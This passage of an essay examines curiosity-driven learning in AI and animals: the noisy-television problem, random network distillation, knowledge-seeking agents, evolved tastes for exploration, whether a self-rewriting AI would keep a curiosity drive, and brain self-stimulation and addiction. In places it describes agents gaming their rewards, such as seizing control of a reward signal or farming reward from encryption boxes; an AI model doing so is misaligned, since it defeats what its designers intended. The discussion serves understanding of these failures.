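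Rewarding an agent for prediction error works poorly when the agent can cause random events. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and others put a television into a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could affect the television but couldn't predict what it would show. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently over long runs. In the same study, where there was little noise, agents with no other reward got through more than 11 levels of a Mario game, and two curious agents playing each other at Pong kept up long rallies.

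Burda and colleagues gave the agent something different to predict. They used a neural network with fixed, random settings to turn each image the agent saw into a list of numbers, and trained a second network to produce the same numbers. The second network became accurate on familiar kinds of images and stayed inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error measured novelty. The numbers are meaningless, but the same image always produces the same numbers, so chance doesn't affect the right answer, though it can still affect which images appear.

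Burda and colleagues tested *random network distillation* on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents that never saw the game's score consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run reached 21. These agents picked up keys, because keys open doors to new rooms, but they had no reason to continue an action once it became repetitive, even if it scored points. An agent that also received the game's score often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Burda and colleagues believed theirs was the first method to beat the average human score on this game without watching human players or reading the game's internal state.

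In 2026, Mittal and Gupta compared these methods on a different task, in which a program repeatedly chose which puzzles a model would practise on next. Of the 32 kinds of puzzle, 24 followed a rule that the model could learn and 8 were random. They changed only the program's reward and kept its method of choosing the same.

| Reward for choosing a kind of puzzle | Final accuracy | Practice spent on random puzzles |
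|---|---|---|
| Progress on a fixed test | 0.387 | 22% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25% |
| Prediction error in the features of Pathak and colleagues | 0.347 | 18% |
| Plain prediction error | 0.338 | 50% |
| None (each kind equally likely) | 0.376 | 25% |
| None (only learnable kinds allowed) | 0.391 | 0% |

The agent rewarded for plain prediction error spent half its practice on noise, as the television story predicts. But choosing at random produced a better model than any reward except progress, which beat random choice by only 0.011 in accuracy. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that this lead is narrow. The agent that used the features of Pathak and colleagues avoided noise best, yet its model learned less than one that practised at random, so avoiding noise is not enough to make an agent learn well.

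*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes reliable exploration in the presence of noise as an open problem. It proposes another reward for learning progress, inspired by evidence that people monitor their own learning progress while they explore.

Even a perfect measure of progress arrives too late, because an agent has to decide what to study before it knows what it will learn. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore redefines interest as the progress an agent can expect from further effort. The paper proves, for idealised computations, that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and reports the same trend in three kinds of simple computing system. So an agent can sensibly use its past progress as a guide. But it will also abandon subjects that have stopped yielding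 progress, including any whose best result would take much more work to reach, much as the agent with two buttons gave up on the one that had not yet become rewarding.

### Curiosity in language models

Developers now use rewards of this kind to train language models. When a model learns to reason by trial and error, it often gets a reward only for its final answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists intrinsic motivation among five ways to make a model try more varied approaches. For example, *Count Counts* (2025) describes a method that estimates how unusual a line of reasoning is for the model and adds a reward for unusual ones. It reports that the model's reasoning was more varied and its results on hard problems were clearly better, because it was less likely to stay stuck in a repetitive routine.

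The noisy television problem also arises when a model is rewarded for writing things it finds surprising, because gibberish will earn a high reward. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for surprising sentences but caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so the model cannot make up for a bad answer by being strange. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty that stops a few very unlikely words from dominating the reward.

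A language model can adapt to whatever appears in its input without retraining. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) finds that, in general, no formula can use such a system's predictions to calculate how much an observation would teach it about its surroundings, given any limited amount of experience. The calculation becomes feasible in a more restricted setting, where the system only has to choose which experiments to run.

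The developers of these systems want novelty as a means to better answers, and they weight it accordingly. Whether the trained model comes to want learning for its own sake depends on training, which the next section covers.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

After proving that AIXI can stop exploring and miss something better, Laurent Orseau designed an agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) that forms beliefs as AIXI does but receives no outside reward. Its goal is to explore its world completely. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that such an agent faces no conflict between exploring and exploiting, because exploring is how it achieves its goal.

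He also thought knowledge might be the only interesting goal that an agent can't achieve by cheating. An agent that wants a reward signal may take control of the signal and leave it on permanently. But an agent learns nothing by reading a message it wrote to itself, because it already knows what the message says.

Orseau's first agent was *entropy-seeking*, meaning it valued observations that it had thought unlikely. It still had the television problem, and Orseau admitted that it might stare at a detuned screen for ever. Orseau, Marcus Hutter and Tor Lattimore then designed an *information-seeking* agent, which values observations by how much they change its beliefs about which world it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that the two kinds of agent are the same when nothing in the world happens by chance.

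They differ when chance is involved. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In both, the left lever shows one of four pictures at random. The right lever always shows a sun in one world and a moon in the other.

- The entropy-seeker expects 2 bits of surprise from every pull of the left lever. The right lever offers 1 bit on the first pull and nothing afterwards. So it pulls the left lever for ever and never finds out which world it is in.
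- The information-seeker expects nothing from the left lever, because the pictures are equally likely in both worlds. It pulls the right lever once, gains 1 bit, and knows everything that it wanted to know.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proved that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. The agent also avoids traps it could never leave, because there would be nothing to learn there. An agent that only wanted its predictions to be correct might enter such a trap on purpose, since a place where nothing changes is very easy to predict.

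This design comes closest of any in this section to what people usually mean by a love of knowledge, but like AIXI, it is only a mathematical ideal. The agent can also run out of things to learn. After one pull of the right lever, the agent in the example has learned all that its two worlds allow, and it has no preference about what it does afterward.

### How a novelty-seeker gets stuck

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compared many of these formulas on one imaginary machine, which has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice to *inspect* the machine or *play* with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Playing keeps the display on. The buttons then change a digit on the display, and its colour varies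 at random, by rules the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either case.

An agent that inspects can learn everything a player can, plus one more thing. Viteri and colleagues mathematically worked out the best possible strategy under each formula, so poor training cannot explain the failures.

| What the agent's reward measures | What the best strategy does |
|---|---|
| How rarely it has seen each observation | Plays, if it looks at least 64 steps ahead |
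| How badly it predicted each observation | Plays |
| How much control it has over what it sees next (empowerment) | Plays |
| How much information it gains about which world it is in | Inspects |

The results for the first three rows don't depend on any mistake by the agent, which knows exactly how the display works and that it will learn nothing from it. The colour is still unpredictable and the buttons still control the digit, and the formulas reward both properties. The last row assumes that the agent prefers sooner rewards at least slightly to later ones. Without that preference, it would gain 2 bits in total in either mode, because a player who heard no alarm for long enough would gradually become convinced that it would never ring. The agent would then be indifferent between the modes.

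Some reward formulas similar to information gain can lead an agent to learn less so that it can keep changing its beliefs. Suppose four unknown bits define sixteen equally likely worlds. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One formula rewards the agent for the total size of the changes in its probabilities. Learning all four bits at once changes them by 1.875 in total. Learning a single bit changes them by 1, because half of the remaining probability drops to zero and the other half doubles, so learning three bits one at a time earns 3. Viteri and colleagues proved that an agent with this reward chooses the three bits, unless it strongly prefers early rewards.

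Another formula rewards an agent for spreading itself evenly over all the situations it could be in. The formula averages over chance outcomes, so an agent that jumps once to a random situation and stays there can score as well as one that keeps moving. In an example with three possible situations, Viteri and colleagues found that every best strategy jumped once and then stayed put. Herrmann and Schmidhuber make a similar criticism of agents that do keep moving. Once such an agent visits every situation equally often, it has no reason to do anything else, and its learning stagnates.

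An agent rewarded for compression progress might also get stuck repeating one activity. Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and said he expected such an agent to do science and make art (The New Atlantis, 2009). Yudkowsky objected from the audience that the agent could get far more reward by building a box that picks a secret key at random, uses it to encrypt a long string of 1s, shows the agent the result, and then reveals the key.

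Suppose the string has a million digits. The agent first sees a million bits that look like noise and adds them all to its record. When the key arrives, the agent can replace those bits with the key and a short instruction to write a million 1s, which saves nearly a million bits. The box can do this again with each new key, and scientific discoveries would have great difficulty producing savings as quickly.

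How long the trick works depends on how the designer measures progress. If the reward is how much the record shortens, every new key earns the full amount. Schmidhuber's rule is stricter because the agent tests the old and new compressors on the same record, including the key. A compressor that has already learned to find and use keys will shorten the new record without improving, so the agent will earn nothing more. But a neural network that needs fresh training for each key does improve every time, so its agent would keep earning rewards from new keys. Viteri and colleagues also found a case in which an agent that maximises compression progress learns less than it could, though they leave open whether a better-informed compressor would avoid this.

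*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits a critic named Rayhawk with a similar objection, that some things interesting by this definition would not interest a human. If the boxes kept yielding reward, the agent's best plan would be to turn its galaxies into boxes and open them one after another. Each key would be new to it, and it would have no reason to look at anything else.

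## Whether evolution or training makes curiosity an end in itself

The curious agents in the last section loved learning because a designer had written it into their reward, but nobody did that for humans. Evolution selects for leaving more offspring, and training selects for scoring well on the training tasks. Neither selects directly for fascination with the universe, but either might produce it if wanting to know things helped an agent reproduce or score well. A successor's curiosity would then depend on how far training turns a useful habit into a final value, and on what the AI does with that value once it can rewrite itself.

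### A taste in place of a calculation

The psychologist Clark Hull held that all behaviour serves bodily needs such as hunger, either directly or through learned associations. On that theory, a rat explores because exploring has led to food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, review the evidence against it. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. Learned associations also fade when the pairing stops, but animals keep seeking chances to explore even when exploring brings no other reward. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the motive to explore.

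It isn't obvious why evolution would have made curiosity an end in itself. An animal that wanted only descendants, and understood the world well, would investigate whenever that helped it have them. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) uses a simple model to explain why people want anything besides descendants. In the model, an agent that wants only descendants does better than one with other tastes, provided it understands perfectly how the world works. But if the agent makes mistakes, evolution can do better by making it like some acts for their own sake.

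In the model, an animal can take an option or leave it, and each choice gives it some chance of living long enough to breed. The animal estimates the difference between the two chances, adds a fixed liking for the option, and takes the option if the total is above zero. Samuelson and Swinkels mostly discuss food, but the option could equally be to go and look at the source of a strange noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal sees the danger of looking but not all the benefits, so it always underrates looking by 5 percentage points:

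| Noise | True effect of looking on its chance of breeding | Its own estimate | Estimate plus a liking worth 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rustle in the grass | +3 | −2 | +3 |
| A growl from a cave | −8 | −13 | −8 |

The liking makes the animal look into the rustle but still stay away from the cave. Without it, the animal would ignore both noises and miss the benefit of looking into the rustle. A liking worth 20 points would send it into the cave. An animal that judged both noises correctly would do best with no liking, because a liking worth 5 points would make it look into noises even when doing so lowered its chances by 4.

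A well-adjusted taste makes up for the part of an act's value that an animal doesn't understand. Samuelson and Swinkels say that evolution need not give people a taste for courtship if they already like sex and know what leads to it. They also explain why evolution adjusts tastes instead of supplying the missing knowledge. If some people like carrots slightly more than others, selection will favour those whose appetite works out best, however complicated the effects of carrots are. Evolving a brain that already knows about vitamin A would take far more trial and error.

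This gives the hopeful side a mechanism by which a means becomes an end, since the animal likes looking and need not know what purpose that liking serves. But the mechanism depends on the animal's poor judgement. In the model, the optimal strength of the taste for looking falls to zero as judgement becomes perfect.

### Searching for a reward that works

Singh and colleagues tested a similar idea with simulated animals. They chose a measure of evolutionary success, such as meals eaten in a lifetime, and searched for the reward that would lead a learning animal to eat the most meals. They wanted to know whether the best reward would be given only for eating.

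In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. Two of the corners held boxes, and which two varied from one animal's world to the next. To eat, the animal had to open a closed box and take the food at the next step, before the food escaped. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. The experiment tested 54,000 reward functions, which depended only on whether the animal was hungry and whether each box was open.

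The best reward was highest for eating, but it was also higher than usual when a box began to open. The effect was clearest in worlds where the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. There, a hungry animal with the best reward received −0.05 at each step, but only −0.01 when a box was just opening. The animal therefore spent the first half of its life playing with empty boxes. When food appeared, it already knew the way to both boxes and how to open them, and it went on to eat more than any animal with a reward based on eating alone. Some rewards made animals open boxes even more often, and those animals ate less because they didn't stop for the food.

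The second experiment produced something closer to curiosity. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. It couldn't see the worm until it stood on it, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned as if everything it needed to know was in front of it, so it kept expecting food where it had once found food. Singh and colleagues considered rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for novelty:

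Reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is zero for an immediate repeat, 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. The best reward had a = 0.147 and b = 0.989, which puts nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on food. Birds with this reward ate about 409 worms in a life of 10,000 steps. Birds that moved at random ate about 60, and birds whose only reward was for eating got stuck and ate about one.

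This bird plans ahead to get its reward, so visiting a neglected corridor is an end for it, at least in the thin sense that applies to any machine that maximises a formula. It also remains an end, because the bird always needs to search. Engineers sometimes add rewards that help an agent learn faster and stop mattering once it has learned the task, but Singh and colleagues point out that such rewards would not have helped the bird.

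They also found that the best rewards reflected what was the same in every world, such as the need to open a box before eating, while each animal learned for itself what varied, such as where the boxes were. Investigation is useful in almost every world, so a process that selects rewards across many worlds, as evolution does, might well favour rewarding it. However, the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on, and they included novelty because they expected it to help.

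### Better planners need it less

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many moves ahead the bird could plan. This time it could see the worm, which was never more than eight moves away. For each planning depth, they searched for the best mixture of the food reward and the novelty bonus.

A bird that planned no moves ahead wandered at random whatever its reward was. A bird that planned eight or more moves ahead went straight to the worm, and the bonus couldn't improve on that. Between these extremes the bonus helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two moves further ahead. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other limitations. They conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from any goal other than its designer's.

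Their next experiment brought back the invisible worm. They compared the forgetful bird with a bird that kept track of which corridors it had searched since its last meal and took this into account when it planned:

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Forgetful, with a reward for eating only | 0.01 |
| Moves at random | 6 |
| Forgetful, with the best novelty bonus | 75 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 115 |

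The bird that remembers also goes from corridor to corridor, but it does so because it has worked out where the worm might be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to explore for the same kind of reason. A drive to explore is better than having neither a drive nor a good method, but calculating where to look is better than relying on the drive.

An agent's limits can also make the opposite of curiosity useful. In a third experiment, the world had a dark room in the middle, where the animal couldn't tell one square from another and its predictions kept failing. The best reward strongly punished the animal for being in places it predicted badly, and gave only a slight bonus for actions it had seldom tried. With this reward, the animal learned to take the longer route around the room and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, almost as many as the best possible animal. With a reward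 for eating alone, it kept going in and out of the room and ate about 14. Evolution acting on this animal would have made it dislike whatever it couldn't predict.

Even a superintelligence that planned very well might have a use for a drive. Eight moves were enough for the bird only because its world had nine squares. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, a later paper in the same line of research, starts from the idea that every learning agent is limited in practice by its computing power, its way of representing the world or the amount of data it has. A successor that managed a galaxy might also face problems too large for it to plan through, and might do better with a rough rule such as "look into anything that hasn't been checked for a while". But it could follow such a rule without caring about it, and drop the rule when a better one came along.

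In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet, Schneider and colleagues at MIT searched for programs that would make an agent curious. They wrote a small programming language for intrinsic rewards and generated about 52,000 programs of up to seven operations. They tried half of them on an agent in a simple grid world and scored each program by how many different squares the agent visited. Most did badly, and only about one in 200 clearly stood out. On other tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making a simulated robot hop, the best programs matched or beat curiosity rewards designed by human researchers.

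Alet and colleagues also searched for the best way to combine curiosity with the reward for the task, and the winning formula changed with the agent's age. If i is the curiosity reward, r is the task reward, and s is the fraction of the agent's life that has passed, the agent receives:

((1 + i − s) × i + s × r) / (1 + i)

With i at a typical small value of 0.1, the two parts change like this:

| Part of life passed | What curiosity adds | Weight on the task reward |
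|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0 |
| Half | 0.055 | 0.45 |
| All | 0.009 | 0.91 |

The agent's reward comes only from novelty at the start of its life and almost entirely from the task by the end. This fits Alet and colleagues' starting hypothesis that evolution found curiosity as a way to make young animals explore early enough to benefit from what they learn. A designer who wanted only a capable AI might do the same on a larger scale, with a strong drive at first that fades as the AI learns to plan its own investigations. But the researchers found the formula on a single task, the spacecraft, and it relies on knowing in advance how long the agent will live. The spacecraft task also stays the same throughout the agent's life, whereas the bird had to keep its bonus to the end because its worms kept moving.

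### What a creature needs before curiosity pays

Curiosity has to suit an agent's world and way of life as well as its limits. One of the two readers described earlier, who replied to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, named four conditions for it: memory, a use for what the creature learns, a long enough life, and a world with some surprises but not too many. The reader claims that if any one of these is missing, curiosity stops being useful and does not emerge, and uses the conditions to explain why plants are never curious, why plant-eating animals are not very curious, and why the young are more curious than the old. The same reasoning applies to other abilities. For example, an AI will not learn to use memory if its training world changes too fast for memories to help.

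The reader then considers play, which serves much the same purpose as curiosity. A kitten trips over its own paws as it pounces, and an adult cat that hunted so badly would starve. The kitten has to practise because its genes can't hold everything a cat needs to know, and a grown cat's brain can't be copied into it. The makers of a robot cat, however, could copy one trained network into every new body, and the network would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to that body's quirks. The reader also cites real robots whose controllers trained in many varied simulations and then adapted quickly to the physical world.

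AIs might escape the conditions in other ways. Machines can share raw experience, whereas people can pass on only what they can put into words or demonstrate. Machines can also learn from records of what people have tried. The reader mentions the vast amount of video of people doing things, including idiotic stunts, and suggests that humans may explore so much, and make so many mistakes, that an AI need not explore much itself.

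Copying helps only with things that some copy, or some human, has already learned. The reader's answer, described earlier, is that a fleet can investigate new questions by having each robot stick stubbornly to one hypothesis. That would work for cheap robots facing problems that end quickly in success or failure, but less well for a single AI that spent years on one problem with no other copies to learn from. Such an AI would have a long life, a memory and plenty of surprises, so it would meet all four conditions, and something in it would have to decide which surprises to follow up.

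Animals offer a rough check on these conditions. Parrots, dogs, cats and humans suffer when they have nothing to do, while spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem able to do very little for long periods. The first group tend to have larger brains, live longer, have fewer young and face a wider range of circumstances. The second group adapt mostly by selection, in which many young die and those that happen to suit their environment survive. Insects and nematode worms can learn little, and their brain wiring seems to vary little within a species. An animal that must learn to survive needs some way of avoiding activities it can no longer learn from.

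The comparison fits the conditions but is weak evidence. People usually infer that an alligator isn't bored because it isn't moving, but an animal saving energy also stays still. Large brains, long lives and small families also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. The octopus is an awkward case, since most kinds are notably inquisitive but live for only a year or two. All these animals evolved and can't copy their brains, so we can learn little from them about machines that can.

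### What training can tell apart

AI training, like evolution, selects for what a system does. The reader who lists the conditions thinks an AI will learn to be curious if curiosity helps it get more reward, but that concerns only behaviour. If two networks investigate equally well, one because it estimates what the answers are worth and the other because it wants to know, they get the same score, so training doesn't favour either.

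The two networks' scores differ only on tasks where investigating is a waste. Suppose that ten training tasks in a thousand contain something intriguing but useless, and that the network that values knowledge for its own sake loses 1 per cent of its score on each of those. Its overall score falls by about 0.01 per cent, which puts very little pressure on a love of learning. The other network may lose more than that through the effort of making estimates. If half the tasks contained such distractions, the loss would be 0.5 per cent and the pressure would be much stronger. Whether an AI comes to value useless knowledge may therefore depend on how much of it the training tasks contain.

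Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training can turn means into ends. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine an AI that wants 200 different things, none of them humanlike. One is for computer code to use memory elegantly. This taste once helped the AI reach some other goal, and it kept the taste after outgrowing the goal. A taste for investigating seems at least as likely to become an end in itself, since investigating helps with far more tasks than elegant code does. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, but that these would very probably differ from human curiosity.

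Alet and colleagues searched widely for useful forms of curiosity and found programs that work, but few people would recognise them as a wish to understand. The best one trained a network to guess which action the agent had just taken, and rewarded the agent when the guess changed sharply from one situation to the next. The researchers had never seen this idea proposed. Another successful program was so complicated that they had trouble working out what it did.

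The motives of language models are particularly hard to judge because the models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people often write about how much they enjoy discovering things. A model can learn to describe that enjoyment very well without feeling it. Soares adds that even if an AI had some process like a human emotion, the process might not be connected to the AI's motives as it is in a human. If a language model with no task chose to study prime numbers, that would be evidence about how it explores and what text it learned from, but very little evidence about what it values. A better test would be whether it kept investigating when doing so meant giving up something else it was trying to get, and when it had reason to think the answer would never be useful.

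### Whether an agent would add, keep or remove the drive

An AI that could rewrite its own mind might undo the effects of its training. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could persuade an AI without curiosity to add some by describing the pleasure of finding things out. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it changed itself to seek happiness, it would be happy and never want to change back. But it can also predict that there would be fewer cubes, so it refuses.

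They ask the reader to imagine the reverse. An alien offers you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg not to be changed back, but that gives you no reason to take it now. Likewise, an AI that cared only about cubes would not want to be given curiosity. Even an AI that wanted to feel good would have little reason to make that feeling depend on discovering things when it could feel good all the time.

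This argument is strong against the idea that every capable mind would come to love learning, whatever values it started with. A mind judges a proposed change to itself by its present values, so if those give no weight to learning for its own sake, it would need another reason to adopt the drive. One might be that the drive worked better than its own calculations of when learning is useful. This is possible for a limited agent. If the forgetful bird couldn't improve its memory but could choose its own reward, it would do well to choose the novelty bonus. An agent able to redesign itself would more probably improve its memory.

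Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI might replace a curiosity drive with something more efficient that would never waste time on useless puzzle games. Whether it would do so depends on whether it merely has the drive or also values what the drive leads to. Suppose an AI has already made every discovery that would help it produce cubes. It has 1,000 units of resources left, and each unit makes one cube. It could make fifty more discoveries, but each would take 2 units and none would help it make cubes. The drive would make it pursue all fifty.

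| What the AI values | Its score if it keeps the drive | Its score if it removes the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes only | 900 | 1,000 |
| Cubes, and each discovery as much as three cubes | 1,050 | 1,000 |

The first AI will remove its urge if it can, because the urge gets in its way. The second will keep its urge, for the same reason that the cube-maker refused to become happy. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for the second case in a footnote, where they say that AIs face a natural pressure to pursue information more efficiently if they "don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way".

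An AI that valued each discovery only as much as one cube would have no reason to remove that value either. It would skip all fifty discoveries, because each would mean giving up more than one cube, and make 1,000 cubes. Valuing something as an end makes an agent do worse by its own standards only if the urge to pursue it overrides the agent's judgement of how it compares with its other ends.

People treat their own motives in much the same way. They take pills to weaken their appetite for food, but few would take one that killed their interest in the world. Another reader of Soares's post knows that his wish to go on living evolved because it helped spread his genes, but says he wouldn't be content to die even if he had a million offspring. Others could persuade him to accept death if it would achieve the things he himself cares about, though he would still rather live. For him, survival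 has become an end that he weighs against other ends, whether or not it spreads his genes.

Powerful minds might have curiosity drives by default, as suggested earlier, and still lose them. If the easiest route to a very capable AI goes through a period of strong curiosity, the AI would begin with a drive to learn. Whether it stayed curious would depend on what had become of that drive by the time the AI could change itself. If its designers had let the drive fade, as in the formula that Alet and colleagues found, little would be left to keep. If the drive was still strong and the AI had come to value what it led to, the AI would protect it as it protected its other goals. The experiments with birds and boxes don't show which is more likely, because none of those agents could alter its own reward.

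Yudkowsky and Soares give one reason to doubt that the AI would value what the drive led to. They say humans believe knowledge is worth seeking partly because their culture admires curiosity, and not only because they have an impulse to investigate. Training might produce the impulse without the belief. However, an AI that learned from human writing would have encountered the belief many times, though it might not have adopted it.

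An AI that kept its drive as an end might keep something very unlike a human love of learning. Suppose the forgetful bird valued its bonus as an end and could rewrite itself. Even if it gave itself a perfect memory, it would still want to visit whichever of the same three corridors it had neglected longest, forever.

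## People who stop seeking novelty: addiction, routine and contemplative practice

An AI that could rewrite its own mind would have to decide whether to keep its curiosity. People cannot rewrite their minds, but they are the only animals known to think about their own curiosity and judge whether it is good for them. Many people stop looking for new things. Some find a reward so strong that they want little else, some settle happily into a routine, and some train for years to be free of craving. If high intelligence always brought a lasting love of novelty, we would expect people who stop seeking it to be very rare or not very intelligent.

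### The rat that stopped wandering

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds was putting electrodes into rats' brains at McGill University when one electrode missed its target. The rat got a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a box, and it kept going back. Olds at first assumed the shock made the rat curious, as he recalled in a 1956 article excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. He changed his mind when he found he could lead the rat almost anywhere by rewarding each step with a small shock. He then kept it hungry for a day and put food at both ends of a T-shaped platform, with a shock halfway along one arm. The rat ran to the place where it got the shock, stopped there and never went on to the food.

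*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery that rats would step on a pedal to shock their own brains. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) described how they behaved. After its first shock, a rat with a well-placed electrode searched eagerly, sniffing in every corner and handling whatever lay in its path until it stepped on the pedal again. After the second or third press it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second. Some rats reached 7,000 presses an hour. Well-fed rats would also cross a grid that hurt their feet to reach another pedal, and they bore more pain for it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would bear for a meal.

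These rats could still learn. Olds trained one group of hungry rats to run a maze for the shock and another group for food. The shock group's first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. By the end they ran as fast as the food group.

A strong reward stops an animal from searching partly because the animal gives up more by searching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trying something new takes ten minutes, during which the animal gets no reward. One attempt in a hundred finds an option that gives 1 more unit of reward per minute than the present one for the remaining 5,000 minutes, so an attempt is worth 50 units on average. An animal that now gets 1 unit per minute gives up 10 units and should search, while one that gets 20 per minute gives up 200 and should stay where it is. The electrode probably also makes success less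 likely, since few things in a rat's world could be more rewarding.

It may also remove the discomfort that normally gets an animal moving. *Against Against Boredom* compares boredom with simulated annealing, a computer method in which a program sometimes makes a move that looks worse so that it doesn't get stuck on a solution that is only better than similar ones. On this account, people feel bad when their situation stops improving, which pushes them to try something else. A rat that gets a reward at every press would never have that feeling.

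The brain may control how much to explore separately from how well it learns. Theorists have proposed that a higher background level of dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, favours exploiting known rewards over exploring. In *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019) blocked dopamine receptors in rats that had to choose among options with changing payoffs. The rats made many more random choices but learned just as well.

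Some rats pressed the pedal until they were exhausted, but others did not. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Another, whose electrode was further forward, pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. This second rat's want weakened as it was satisfied, like the wants of the agent with the square roots.

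### A patient with a dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had put an electrode into her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She carried on despite several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm, and in the last two years covered by the report she had frequent attacks of anxiety and spells of almost complete inactivity. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report.

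Two details suggest that she was not simply a contented exploiter. She often tampered with the device to make the current stronger, so she was still exploring, though only by varying one setting. She also begged at times for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break. Like the woman who reads gossip at midnight and wishes she could stop, she was driven to do something she did not fully value. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two other patients who stimulated themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Portenoy and colleagues found that her verbal abilities got worse during stimulation, while her visual and spatial abilities improved.

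### Search in ordinary addictions

Most addictions are weaker than this, and the evidence on how addicted people explore is mixed. *Biases in the Explore–Exploit Tradeoff in Addictions* (Morris, Baek and colleagues, 2015) compared 32 people with alcohol use disorder, most of whom had not drunk for some weeks, with 55 healthy volunteers of similar age and sex. Participants pressed a key to stop a clock hand that went round once in five seconds, which won or lost them up to £200. Every part of the clock paid the same on average, so the task measured how willing people were to try the parts they knew least about. People with alcohol use disorder were less willing than the healthy volunteers, whether they stood to win or to lose. But those with more severe problems did not explore less than those with milder ones, and obese people, with or without binge eating, explored about as much as healthy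 volunteers.

Wiehler, Chakroun and Peters (2021), in *Attenuated Directed Exploration during Reinforcement Learning in Gambling Disorder*, found that gamblers also did less of this deliberate exploring. Campbell, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Electrophysiological Markers of Aberrant Cue-Specific Exploration in Hazardous Drinkers*, asked 27 hazardous drinkers and 26 other people to choose 350 times among three pictures of drinks that paid off at different rates, replacing one picture with a new one every few turns. The drinkers tried new pictures of alcohol more often than the other group did, but new pictures of other drinks less often.

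Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder*, retested 83 people with various drug problems after a year. In the first round, drug users had tended to switch choices even when the old ones were working, which is the opposite of getting stuck. They had also learned more slowly from losses than healthy people, and still did a year later. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports no link between how people explore in games of this kind and their results on psychiatric assessments.

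So the picture of the addict as a pure exploiter fits Olds's rats better than it fits people. The experiments were also short games, and they don't show whether the drinkers explored less before they began to drink. Outside the laboratory, an addicted person may be very inventive about finding money for the next dose, but this would be investigation as a means to satisfy a desire that has displaced most others.

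Someone who thinks capable minds love learning can call these cases malfunctions. Evolution did not prepare brains for electrodes or distilled alcohol, any more than it prepared Omohundro's bird for a shiny bumper. This reply works well for animals, whose rewards normally come from the world. An AI that can alter itself might be able to change its own reward at any time, though one that wanted only titanium cubes would have no reason to do so.

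### Intelligence without initiative

Some people lose interest in almost everything without finding a substitute. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his pool, took a few strokes, stopped, and sank. He knew that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but this did not bother him. He had two large tumours in his brain, one of them pressing on the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to start voluntary action. Over the next few weeks, this previously energetic man began to spend entire days in bed without feeling bored or impatient.

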